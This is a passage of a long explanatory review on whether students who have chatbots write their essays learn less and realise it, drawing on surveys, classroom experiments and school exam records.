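# Students who have chatbots write their essays: whether they think they are learning, and whether the choice is stupid

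## What students hand over, and why people misjudge their own learning

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, write fluent prose on almost any subject in reply to a typed request. Universities rely heavily on essays, both to teach and to assess, and a student can now paste an essay question into a chatbot, get an answer of the right length within a minute, and hand it in. People arguing about this practice often confuse three questions: how much students learn when a chatbot writes for them, how much they believe they learn, and whether the choice is foolish. A student who learns nothing may be fully aware of it or may feel well informed, and calling the student stupid would be a different criticism in each case.

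*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Of these students, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, but that share was up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

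The two figures differ so much because the 94% covers any of nine uses and the 12% covers only one. HEPI asked students which of the nine they had ever tried when preparing assessed work. A student who once asked a chatbot to explain a term from a lecture counts toward the 94% just as much as one who has submitted ten generated essays. The 12% are the students who ticked the item at the far end of the list. The poll also asked which uses students considered acceptable.

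| Use of generative AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explain concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarise a relevant article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggest ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structure the student's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Search the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Generate text, which the student then edits and includes | 25% | 23% |
| Generate text and edit it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
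| Generate visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Include generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

Three of these rows involve text that a chatbot wrote, and students could tick more than one, so the share who have used generated text in at least one of these ways is between 25% and 54%. The 12% may be too low, since it depends on students admitting to something most other students do not accept, and 42% of the sample said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off using AI. It also counts students who pasted a single sentence together with those who pasted a whole essay.

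Contractor and Reyes (2025) found a similar pattern in the United States. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, they surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, in the winter of 2024–25. Among those who used AI, 85.1% had it explain concepts and 25.2% had it write essays. Contractor and Reyes suspect that the essay figure is lower because students are reluctant either to have AI write for them or to admit it.

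### Delegation and tutoring use

Suppose a teacher asks for about 500 words on what holds back carbon capture. The student has to weigh technology, cost and policy, decide which matters most, and back the choice with examples. (Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a question much like this in an experiment at Middlebury.)

A student might paste the question into a chatbot, skim the answer, change a phrase or two and submit it. This is delegation, in which a chatbot produces the text that the student hands in. Or she might read an introduction to the subject, ask the chatbot why separating carbon dioxide from other gases takes so much energy, and draft an argument that cost is the real obstacle. She then asks for the best objection, and the chatbot replies that costs may fall once governments pay for early plants, which would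 make policy the deeper problem. She has to decide whether that defeats her argument, and she writes the answer herself. This is tutoring use, in which a chatbot explains, questions or criticises while the student does the writing. Contractor and Reyes call delegation "automation" and tutoring use "augmentation".

Many uses fall in between. If a student writes six bullet points and has the chatbot turn them into paragraphs, she has delegated the text, but the judgement about cost was hers. If she has it summarise the reading and then writes the whole essay herself, she has still skipped some of the work behind it. When Contractor and Reyes asked a separate panel of 51 undergraduates and 50 instructors about ten academic tasks, only 21.6% thought that AI works *with* the student when it summarises a text, while most thought it does the work *for* them.

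Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, try to order this middle ground by how much of the planning, monitoring and evaluating the writer keeps and how many parts of the writing she hands to the AI. They call reliance "instrumental" when she hands over surface tasks but keeps the substance, and "dependent" when she hands over the ideas and argument too. In their survey of 382 undergraduates, critical checking of the output and wholesale dependence on it behaved as separate traits rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a student could inspect a generated essay closely and still submit it.

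A chatbot's design does not determine how students use it. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools from four courses. Teachers had built several of the tools to ask guiding questions and give hints, but students mainly used them to get answers. Where a tool was optional, use bunched around deadlines, and 59% of a semester's interactions fell in a single exam week. Where AI was part of the course structure, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word. A student who does that could honestly tell a pollster that she uses AI to explain concepts, so the top row of the HEPI table probably includes some students who use AI to get answers.

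### What an essay is for

The teacher sets the 500-word essay on carbon capture partly to get evidence of what students understand. A student has to understand both cost and policy to defend a choice of one as the main obstacle, so a marker can infer that understanding from the essay. The teacher also expects students to learn by writing. Hossain and Nawmi, drawing on older research into composition, argue that the struggle to write is part of how writers develop their thinking.

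Having a chatbot write an essay undermines both of the essay's purposes. The essay becomes poor evidence of what the student knows, even if they know the subject well, because the marker is reading prose the student didn't write. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* (2026), many academics have already concluded that submitted writing is "no longer a reliable indicator" of what students have learned. The student also misses the learning that comes from writing, whether or not anyone marks the essay.

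Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model to explain the loss of learning. A student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing, both of which add to her knowledge. The essay's quality depends on her writing and her knowledge, so a student who wants a good mark has a reason to do both. Using a chatbot as a tutor raises the return on research, because it can explain the hard parts of the reading. If she has the chatbot write the essay, its quality no longer depends on her own work, so she puts less effort into both writing and reading. The predicted loss therefore goes beyond writing practice. Its size depends on whether she has other reasons to read, such as an upcoming exam without a chatbot or curiosity about the topic.

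Psychologists separate performance from learning. Performance is what a person observably does during a task, with any supports that are present. Learning is a lasting change in what the person knows or can do, which has to be demonstrated later, without the supports. For essays, this gives two measurements. One is assisted performance, the quality of work done while the chatbot is available. The other is the result of an unaided test, meaning a later test or essay done without the chatbot.

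Research on chatbots has often reported better performance as if it were learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, take the example of a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning and reported an effect of 0.7 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of scores). This is a large effect for education, but they think it probably reflects success at the immediate task. In another study they cite, undergraduates gave better feedback to their peers with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once the assistance stopped.

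### How people judge their own learning

If a good essay is poor evidence of learning for the marker, it may be poor evidence for the student too. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that cognitive psychologists have largely rejected the idea that people can look into their memory and see how much is there. A judgement of learning, a person's own estimate of how much they have learned or will remember, is an informed guess from cues. One cue is how much information comes to mind, right or wrong. It works tolerably well because people can usually bring more to mind about things they know. It fails on very hard questions where the most common answer is wrong, because the answers people give with more confidence are then less likely to be correct.

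Another cue is fluency, the ease with which a person reads or produces material. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes how a student who rereads a chapter takes the ease of the second reading for comprehension, when it may come only from having seen the words before. Information that comes readily to mind during study can mislead her in the same way, because the page contains prompts that the exam will not. A generated essay on carbon capture is very easy to read. A student who skims it before submitting it follows each sentence without trouble, and can easily mistake following the argument for being able to make it.

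Bjork and Bjork explain the error by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well the memory is connected to other things the person knows, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind right now. Current performance depends entirely on retrieval strength, but the conditions that raise retrieval strength fastest are not the ones that build storage strength. In their theory, the easier something already is to recall, the less studying it again adds to storage strength. A little forgetting between study sessions therefore helps, provided the learner then has to work to recall the material.

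Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow apparent progress but improve later recall. Examples are spacing out study sessions, mixing topics instead of finishing one before starting the next, varying the setting, and testing oneself instead of rereading. In one experiment, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids, either mixing the problem types or practising one type at a time. A week later, those who had mixed them solved 63% of new problems, while the others solved 20%.

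Learners tend not to notice which way of studying works better. In another experiment, people studied paintings by 12 artists, with some artists' works shown in a block and others' mixed together, and then had to identify who had painted new examples. They did better with the artists whose works had been mixed, but most said that blocks had helped them more. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) reports that even after researchers told participants that 90% of people learn better from mixed practice, most still believed that they had learned better from blocks. Successful students have a further reason to resist advice, because their current habits got them into university.

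Essay writing draws most directly on the generation effect, which is the finding that people remember an answer better when they produce it than when someone shows it to them. Contractor and Reyes trace the finding to 1978 papers by Jacoby and by Slamecka and Graf. Writing an essay is almost all generation, since the writer has to come up with the claim, the order, the examples and the sentences. When a student delegates the essay, the chatbot generates all of these and she at most reads them. When she uses the chatbot as a tutor, she still does some of the work, though how much depends on whether she tries to answer before she asks.

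Bjork and Bjork stress, however, that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the background to respond to it. A student who has no idea what carbon capture is will not learn it by staring at an empty page, and an explanation from a chatbot may be what makes the rest of the struggle productive. The experiments behind the theory used material such as keystrokes, paintings and formulas, so extending it to a 500-word argument is reasonable but still an inference.

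Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People did it long before chatbots, for example by writing reminders on sticky notes. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) reported experiments in which offloading improved performance on the task at hand but weakened later memory for whatever people had offloaded. Announcing a memory test in advance made up for some of the loss. The mental capacity that offloading freed helped people form memories only when they had the goal of learning something. One of HEPI's respondents gave a common defence of AI in coursework, that summaries and drafts saved hours of tedium and left room for "critical analysis and deeper understanding". That can be true of a student who wants to understand the subject, but it is unlikely to be true of one who only wants to finish the work.

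Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, want students to pass lower-order tasks to AI, according to a summary in University of Technology Sydney's *Experts warn unstructured AI use in schools risks cognitive atrophy* (2026). But which tasks are lower-order depends on the learner. Summarising an article is a chore for a professor but may be a skill that a first-year student lacks. According to earlier studies reviewed in *Get the unbalance right*, people left to decide for themselves tend to offload more than they need to, and those with less confidence in their own performance are more inclined to do it.

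Delegating an essay to a chatbot may also keep students from discovering that they have misjudged their own learning, because writing tests understanding. A student who cannot finish a paragraph on policy discovers that she does not understand the policy, and she can go back and read. Noticing such gaps is part of metacognition, which means monitoring and directing one's own thinking. Yan and colleagues worry in particular that students who let the tool check a draft against the criteria stop doing the checking that would have shown them what needed work.

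### The Harvard physics experiment

Students can think they learned more from one class than another when they actually learned less. The best-known demonstration comes from a physics course before chatbots. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) studied introductory mechanics classes at Harvard in two semesters. In week 12 of each course, they randomly divided the students between two rooms for two consecutive class meetings. In the meeting on static equilibrium, one instructor lectured while the other ran an active class. The instructors swapped methods for the meeting on fluids, so every student experienced both. The study was completed by 149 students.

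The researchers kept almost everything else the same, including the slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems smoothly while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked round to help, and then saw the same full solution. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The test's author had seen a list of learning objectives but none of the class materials.

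Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active classes. They rated their learning 0.56 SD lower.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this to fluency. Of 17 students they interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 described frustration and confusion. Students who rated the instructor as effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organised and smooth, also reported feeling that they had learned more, by 0.51 SD. Once the statistical model included that rating, the teaching method no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Among students who already knew more physics, the feeling tracked the test score somewhat more closely. Most students writing an essay on a new subject are novices, so they have less knowledge to check the feeling against.

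The test came at the end of the class rather than weeks later, so by Bjork and Bjork's distinction it only partly measures learning. Active teaching also doesn't always produce a mismatch between feeling and score. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar crossover trial with 146 second-year medical students in Texas, using nearly the same survey questions. These students also learned more in the interactive sessions, by 0.27 SD, but they *felt* that they had learned more as well, by 0.56 SD. They had met team-based learning the year before, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so the sessions may have felt less of a struggle. Survey data in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* are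 closer to the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little, though students were not randomly assigned to these classes. The safest reading is that students feel they have learned more when the experience is smoother, but a smoother experience sometimes accompanies more learning and sometimes less.

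### Two rival predictions

The Harvard result concerns lectures and may not apply directly to essays. If it does, a polished essay produced on request should make students overrate their learning even more than a polished lecture does, and students who delegate their essays would wrongly believe they are learning.

But the students in the lecture hall had come to learn physics and spent the session listening and taking notes, which looks much more like learning than pasting a question into a chatbot ten minutes before a deadline. The rival prediction is that students who have chatbots write their essays know they are not learning and do it anyway, because they want the time, the mark or the sleep more.

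The two predictions differ on how students would rate their learning before an unaided test. If students who delegate their essays are mistaken about how much they learn, they will rate their learning about as high as students who wrote their own, and then score lower. If they know they are learning less, their ratings will be lower too. The predictions also differ on whether information would help. When Deslauriers and colleagues showed the 17 interviewees the results of the physics study, 14 said it would change how they studied. Similar evidence might help students who are mistaken, but it would do little for those who already know they are learning less.

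General opinion polls don't show whether students think they are learning when AI writes their essays. In the HEPI survey, 19% of students cited learning more with AI as a reason to use it, and 20% cited learning more without it as a reason to hold back. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes found that 57.5% of students thought AI improved their ability to learn, while in the separate panel of students and instructors, 82.2% said that having AI write essays decreases learning, the highest share for any of the ten tasks. The same person could give both answers without contradiction, since the first question covers every use of AI and the second covers only having it write essays.

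A student may also accept that other people learn less when they have chatbots write their essays, but believe she is an exception, like the participants who placed themselves among the lucky 10%. She would answer correctly if asked about students in general but wrongly if asked about her own last essay.

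## Experiments on memory, learning and overconfidence

In their experiment at Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes had students write an essay, some with access to ChatGPT and others without AI, and tested them on the topic that day. A week later, all the students took another test and wrote a second essay, both without AI. The students who had had access to ChatGPT estimated that week that it had raised their test scores by 3.0 percentage points, close to the 3.9 that Contractor and Reyes measured. Students in several other experiments misjudged themselves much more badly. But most of those experiments used mathematics, programming or logic problems, and the two best-known experiments on essays did not measure how much students thought they had learned.

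### The MIT essay study

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied essay writing at the MIT Media Lab with 54 students from Boston-area universities, split into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, as its only source. Another used Google without AI answers, and the third used no tools. In each of three sessions, the students spent 20 minutes writing an essay on one of three prompts from the SAT, the American college entrance test. One prompt was "should we always think before we speak?" (Scientific American, *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*).

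While they wrote, the students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which recorded the small voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In interviews straight after writing, the ChatGPT group had more trouble than the others quoting from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the ChatGPT group as mostly copying and pasting by the third session, with minimal editing. Few other experiments have followed students who repeatedly delegate their work.

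None of these measures shows what students learned about a subject. The prompts called for an opinion and required no reading, so there was little subject matter to learn. Quoting a sentence tests memory for wording, which the generation effect should strengthen in students who wrote their own. The Google group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools, which suggests that the difficulty with quoting came from not composing the sentences rather than from using an outside source. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more EEG connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed.

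The experiment did not ask students to judge how much they had learned, so the question about ownership comes closest to showing what they believed. Students who had pasted in most of an essay tended to say that it was not fully theirs, which was accurate. This fits only loosely with the prediction that students know what they are giving up, because a student can say the prose is not hers and still think she has absorbed its content.

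The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", a mental deficit that builds up with use and shows later. Most of the evidence for it comes from a fourth session with only 18 students. In that session, students from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and students from the no-tools group used ChatGPT, all on topics they had written about before. The former ChatGPT users showed lower brain connectivity than the no-tools group had in its second and third sessions, but higher than in its first. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that returning to an old topic may draw on different mental resources from starting a new one. He also found it odd that connectivity rose among the students who switched to ChatGPT, since the main result suggested it would fall.

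Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the study, calculated that this design needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups. For the more usual 80% chance, the same calculation gives about 100 participants, and with 54 the chance is roughly 50%.

They also found the EEG statistics hard to check. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them, and did not make clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. They then counted "significant connections", meaning connections stronger in one group than in another. A group can have fewer of these without having weaker brain activity overall.

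According to Stanković and colleagues, the MIT paper reports in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted from memory more accurately in the fourth session than the students who had switched to ChatGPT, and in another that they quoted less accurately. The interviewers also asked students about the arguments in their essays, which would have tested understanding better than quotation does, but the paper gives no results for that question.

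The MIT researchers have become more cautious. In their paper they warned of "a likely decrease in learning skills", but on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project page they call only for more research into "any potential changes in learning skills" and describe all the conclusions as preliminary. Kosmyna rejects the idea that the study found "dumbness in the brain" and says it cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think. The study does give fair evidence that people remember little of the wording of an essay they pasted together a few minutes earlier.

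### Better essays without more knowledge

For *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan, Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or how well they could transfer that knowledge to a new context.

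Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive laziness" to mean leaving the tool to do the planning, checking and evaluating that learners would otherwise do themselves. They based the idea on records of how the students worked, which showed different patterns in the ChatGPT group. They asked the students about their motivation, which was similar across the groups, but not about how much they thought they had learned. The term describes a way of working, so a student could be lazy in this sense and still know that she was learning little.

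This result applies to coursework more directly than most, since the students wrote essays and took a test of what they knew. The group whose essays improved most showed no sign of knowing more. However, revising a draft is very different from pasting in a whole essay, and the ChatGPT of 2024 or earlier wrote less well than current models. With only about 30 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain or loss in knowledge.

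A loss of knowledge may also take time to appear. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4 in November 2024), and the rest could use only ordinary sources such as textbooks, library databases and search engines. He gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Of the 85 students who took it, those who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.5% for the others, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

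Some of this gap probably comes from the ChatGPT users' shorter study time. They spent an average of 3.2 hours on the task, while the others spent 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for hours of study, the difference between the groups fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65, a drop of about 40%. At Middlebury, where both groups worked for about the same time, AI access raised scores. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look. Barcaui's conditions are closer to ordinary coursework, where students often use a chatbot to finish sooner.

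The trial has several weaknesses. Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group avoided chatbots, and he did not test students straight after the presentations. He says the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but his forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%, so the data cannot be used to tell whether those students forgot more or had learned less to begin with. Each student also prepared only one topic, while the test drew evenly on all the topics, so some questions probably covered material that a student had at most heard classmates present.

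Barcaui does not report any measure of how much students thought they would remember, so his trial is evidence about learning only. Preparing a presentation, like writing an essay, requires a student to select material and put it in order. Students in the ChatGPT group could use the chatbot for both but were told not to copy its text word for word. A student who has a chatbot write a whole essay does less of the work than these students did, so it would be surprising if she remembered more.

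### Practice problems and false confidence

In a much larger study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues compared how much pupils thought they had learned with their exam results. The study involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised problems with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, with a version of it that acted as a tutor, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without help.

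On the practice problems, pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with only books and notes, but on the exam they scored 17% lower. (Both figures are relative to the comparison group's score, not percentage points.) Yet the chatbot group did not think they had learned less. Like the students at the smooth physics lecture, they seem to have taken the ease of the session as a sign of learning.

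The tutor version gave hints that teachers had helped to design, and withheld the solutions. Pupils who used it scored 127% higher than the comparison group in practice and about the same on the exam. Contractor and Reyes, in their review of such experiments, put its advantage over the standard chatbot at 0.18 SD on the exam. The hints prevented most of the harm but did not make pupils better judges of their own learning. Pupils with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than the comparison group thought it had, although there was no real difference.

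The 17% figure should not be applied to essays. A pupil who copies the answer to a mathematics problem skips the practice that the exam requires, but a student who reads a generated essay may remember its facts and arguments. GPT-4 also made mistakes in mathematics in 2023, so some pupils may have learned wrong methods from it, which is less likely with newer models. The misjudgement seems more likely to apply to essays, because a finished essay looks at least as much like success as a page of solved problems.

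Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, looked for the same effects in programming. In two laboratory experiments at a German university in June 2024, students spent 45 minutes learning basic Python. They worked through up to 24 short explanations, each with an exercise. Half of the students had a chatbot running GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that was already dated by then. Everyone took a 20-question test without the chatbot before and after the session, and received one euro for each question they solved in the final test.

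The laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting in the first experiment, so Lehmann and colleagues ran a second one with copying enabled. Students asked the chatbot for a solution in 64% of their messages, up from 42% in the first experiment. Those with the chatbot completed 18.0 exercises on average, against 14.3 for those without it. When tested without the chatbot, they improved their scores by 5.0 questions, against 4.2 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

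After the final test, the students rated how much progress they thought they had made. In the first version of the paper, Lehmann and colleagues reported that students overestimated how much the chatbot had helped them. A plausible reason is that students judged their progress by the number of exercises they had got through, a number the chatbot had inflated. This result deserves less weight than the test scores because the abstract of a later version omits it and focuses on how students used the chatbot.

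In exploratory analyses, Lehmann and colleagues found that students who asked for solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while students who asked for explanations understood more. They also studied 113 graduate students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023, and measured how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower marks on later questions. The result held when the researchers used ChatGPT's service outages to separate the effect of the tool from the habits of the students who chose it.

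The equivalent for an essay would be a student judging her progress by the number of pages she has finished. We can't infer much about the size of the effect in writing from its size in programming, but the difference between asking for solutions and asking for explanations is the same as the difference between delegation and tutoring use. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards one way or another of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners towards tutoring use raised later test scores.

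In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland tested how accurately people judge their own scores when they use AI. They had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test with the help of a 2024 or earlier version of ChatGPT. The participants got about 3 more questions right than people who had taken the same test without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident, and their estimates were less accurate.

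These people were judging assisted performance. They took no unaided test, and nobody asked them what they had learned, so the experiment cannot show that people overrate their learning. It does suggest that a student may expect too high a mark for an essay that a chatbot wrote. Experienced software developers made a similar mistake in an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2025), cited by Contractor and Reyes. After working with AI tools, they believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower.

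*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) compared a chatbot with older forms of help for students taking an algorithms course at the University of Victoria in Canada. Twelve students each attended three sessions, one with Microsoft's Copilot (running a model about as capable as GPT-4), one with a human tutor, and one with software that animates algorithms step by step. In each session they watched a lecture, wrote code with the help available, and took a quiz without it. At the start of each session and again after the quiz, they rated how confident they were that they could do this kind of work.

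| Help available | Average rise in confidence (133-point scale) | Average quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Animation software | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Human tutor | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Quiz scores were lowest with the chatbot, and confidence rose more with it than with the human tutor. Yong and colleagues call this combination alarming, but their evidence for the difference in confidence is weaker than for the difference in scores. Their statistical model gives a 97% probability that quiz scores were really higher with the tutor than with the chatbot, but only an 82% probability that confidence really rose more with the chatbot, below the 90% they require for even weak support. The animation software raised confidence the most, and its users did nearly as well on the quiz as those with the tutor, so a large rise in confidence did not necessarily mean poor learning.

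The experiment also had only twelve students, three of whom never asked the chatbot anything. Among all twelve, those who used it more gained *less* confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots make students overconfident by answering their questions. One student failed to find an error, had the chatbot write an entire function, and told the researcher, "I'm doing no learning [in this session], I apologize." The experiment measured confidence about future tasks rather than judgements of learning, and the students were writing code rather than essays, so it has little bearing on whether students who delegate essays are deceived about their learning.

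### Why the Middlebury students judged more accurately

Part of the explanation may be that students in different experiments had similar beliefs about how AI affected their learning, but the actual effects differed. The Middlebury students who had access to AI thought on average that it had made only a small difference to their scores, and they were nearly right. The Turkish pupils with the standard chatbot rated their learning much as everyone else did, but their exam scores were 17% lower. A student who simply assumed that AI made little difference to her learning would have been about right at Middlebury but wrong in Turkey.

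The students also used AI differently. In Lehmann and colleagues' second experiment, most messages to the chatbot asked for solutions, whereas Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of their AI users as using it purely for tutoring and only 9%, about six people, as purely delegating. Six people hardly affect the average belief of a group of about 100, so the average doesn't show whether those six knew how little they would retain. Students who use AI as a tutor also still do the writing themselves, which can reveal gaps in their understanding.

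This difference may matter more as chatbots improve. In Contractor and Reyes's economic model, a student delegates once the chatbot's essay is good enough compared with the one she would have written. All of these experiments used models that are now at least about two years old. Newer models write better essays, so more students should find delegation worthwhile. If so, the accurate beliefs of students who mostly used GPT-4o for tutoring would be a poor guide to what most students believe.

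The studies also asked different questions. Contractor and Reyes asked students how many test questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group, so each student had to think directly about how AI had affected her score. Bastani and colleagues asked pupils about their own learning and then compared the groups. A pupil cannot easily notice that she has learned less than classmates who practised without the chatbot. Students can be right about the effect of AI even if they misjudge their own knowledge. On average, the Middlebury students thought they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, when the true figure was 51%.

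Timing may have helped as well. The Middlebury students gave their estimates a week after using AI and right after an unaided test. By then the material came to mind less easily, and they had just seen how many questions they struggled with. Lehmann and colleagues and Yong and colleagues also asked after a test, but on the same day as the session, when it was still fresh.

But the delay cannot be the whole explanation. The Middlebury students had also rated their knowledge of the topic right after writing their first essay, before they were tested on it. Students with access to AI had spent half an hour with a chatbot, which most of them had used for explanations. They rated their knowledge at about 4.7 out of ten, and students without AI rated theirs at about 4.8, although the students with AI then scored higher on the test.

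## What grades and exam scores from real courses show

Most of the experiments gave students a chatbot for no more than a few hours, on a task the researchers had chosen. School and university records cover months or years in which students picked their own tools and worked for marks that mattered to them. But nobody assigned these students to use AI or go without it, so other differences between them could explain their results. The records also don't include students' own estimates of how much they learned.

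### Homework and exam scores in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, about 90% of its secondary pupils. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked them whether they used generative AI and in which month they had started. Around 80% used it, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers matched the answers to up to 30 months of school records. The pupils sat monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects and did weekly homework on a platform that logged when they opened and submitted each assignment.

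After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their average time per assignment dropped from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on unaided monthly exams fell by 20%. These changes took about six months to reach their full size.

The percentages are shares of the average score among pupils who had not started using AI, so a pupil at that average would lose a fifth of their exam score. The same fall is 1.4 standard deviations, which would be extremely large for almost any influence on schooling. Averaging across subjects inflates this figure because a pupil's good and bad results partly cancel out. Average scores therefore vary less between pupils than scores in a single subject, and dividing by that smaller spread gives a bigger number. The figure for mathematics alone is easier to compare with other studies.

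| Outcome | Change, as % of the average without AI | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, all subjects | +18% | +1.9 |
| Monthly exams, all subjects | −20% | −1.4 |
| Monthly exams, mathematics only | −22% | −0.84 |
| High-school entrance exam, two years or more after starting | −24% | −1.5 |
| College entrance exam, two years or more after starting | −18% | −1.3 |

Scores on the entrance exams fell more slowly. These exams cover several years of material, some of which pupils had learned before they used AI. The evidence for these two rows is weaker because pupils take each exam only once, so they have no earlier scores on it.

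Strömberg and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in scores rather than the scores themselves, because pupils who take up AI may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their scores. For pupils who started using AI in a given month, the researchers took the change in average score since the month before and subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never started. For example, if the average for pupils who started in October fell from 100 in September to 79 in April, while the average for those who never started fell from 100 to 99, the estimated effect would be −21 minus −1, or −20. The researchers did this for every starting month and averaged the results. This method cancels out any constant gap between the two groups and anything that affected everyone equally, such as a hard exam in April.

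The comparison is valid only if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. They did in the months before pupils started using it, when the groups' exam scores differed by only about 0.2%. But a pupil might start using AI in the same month that she loses interest in school, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the whole decline. Strömberg and colleagues reply that declines this steep are rare without AI, since only five pupils who were not using it saw their average fall by more than 20% in six months. The loss also grew with use, from 5% among pupils who reported up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

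The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction, because pupils saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils learn more per hour from homework than from other study, because it makes them practise recalling and applying what they know. They also suggest that pupils who skip homework get less out of their lessons. Pupils may have used AI for smaller school tasks too.

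The results by subject are also puzzling. Scores fell most in the social sciences, especially politics and geography, by an average of 27%. They fell least, by 9%, in Chinese, the subject in which these pupils write compositions in their own language. Yet only 30% to 40% of pupils said they used AI for any particular subject other than mathematics and English. If that was also true of the pupils who had used AI longest, then either those who used it for politics lost far more than 27%, using AI in one subject harms learning in others, or something besides AI pulled scores down. There is better evidence that AI use lowers scores at all, since Bastani and colleagues found a 17% fall in their randomised experiment in Turkey.

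Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 but only 16% behind in June 2025, even though chatbots had improved a great deal in between. Strömberg and colleagues think the gap may have narrowed because pupils or teachers adapted. The loss was larger for strong pupils, at 24% for the third with the best scores before AI and 16% for the weakest third.

### Pupils who took as long over their homework

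Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Strömberg and colleagues treat AI users who finished faster as "outsourcing" their homework, which is close to delegation. This group included 81% of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months. Their homework scores were about the same as chatbots' scores on similar questions, and their exam scores were very low.

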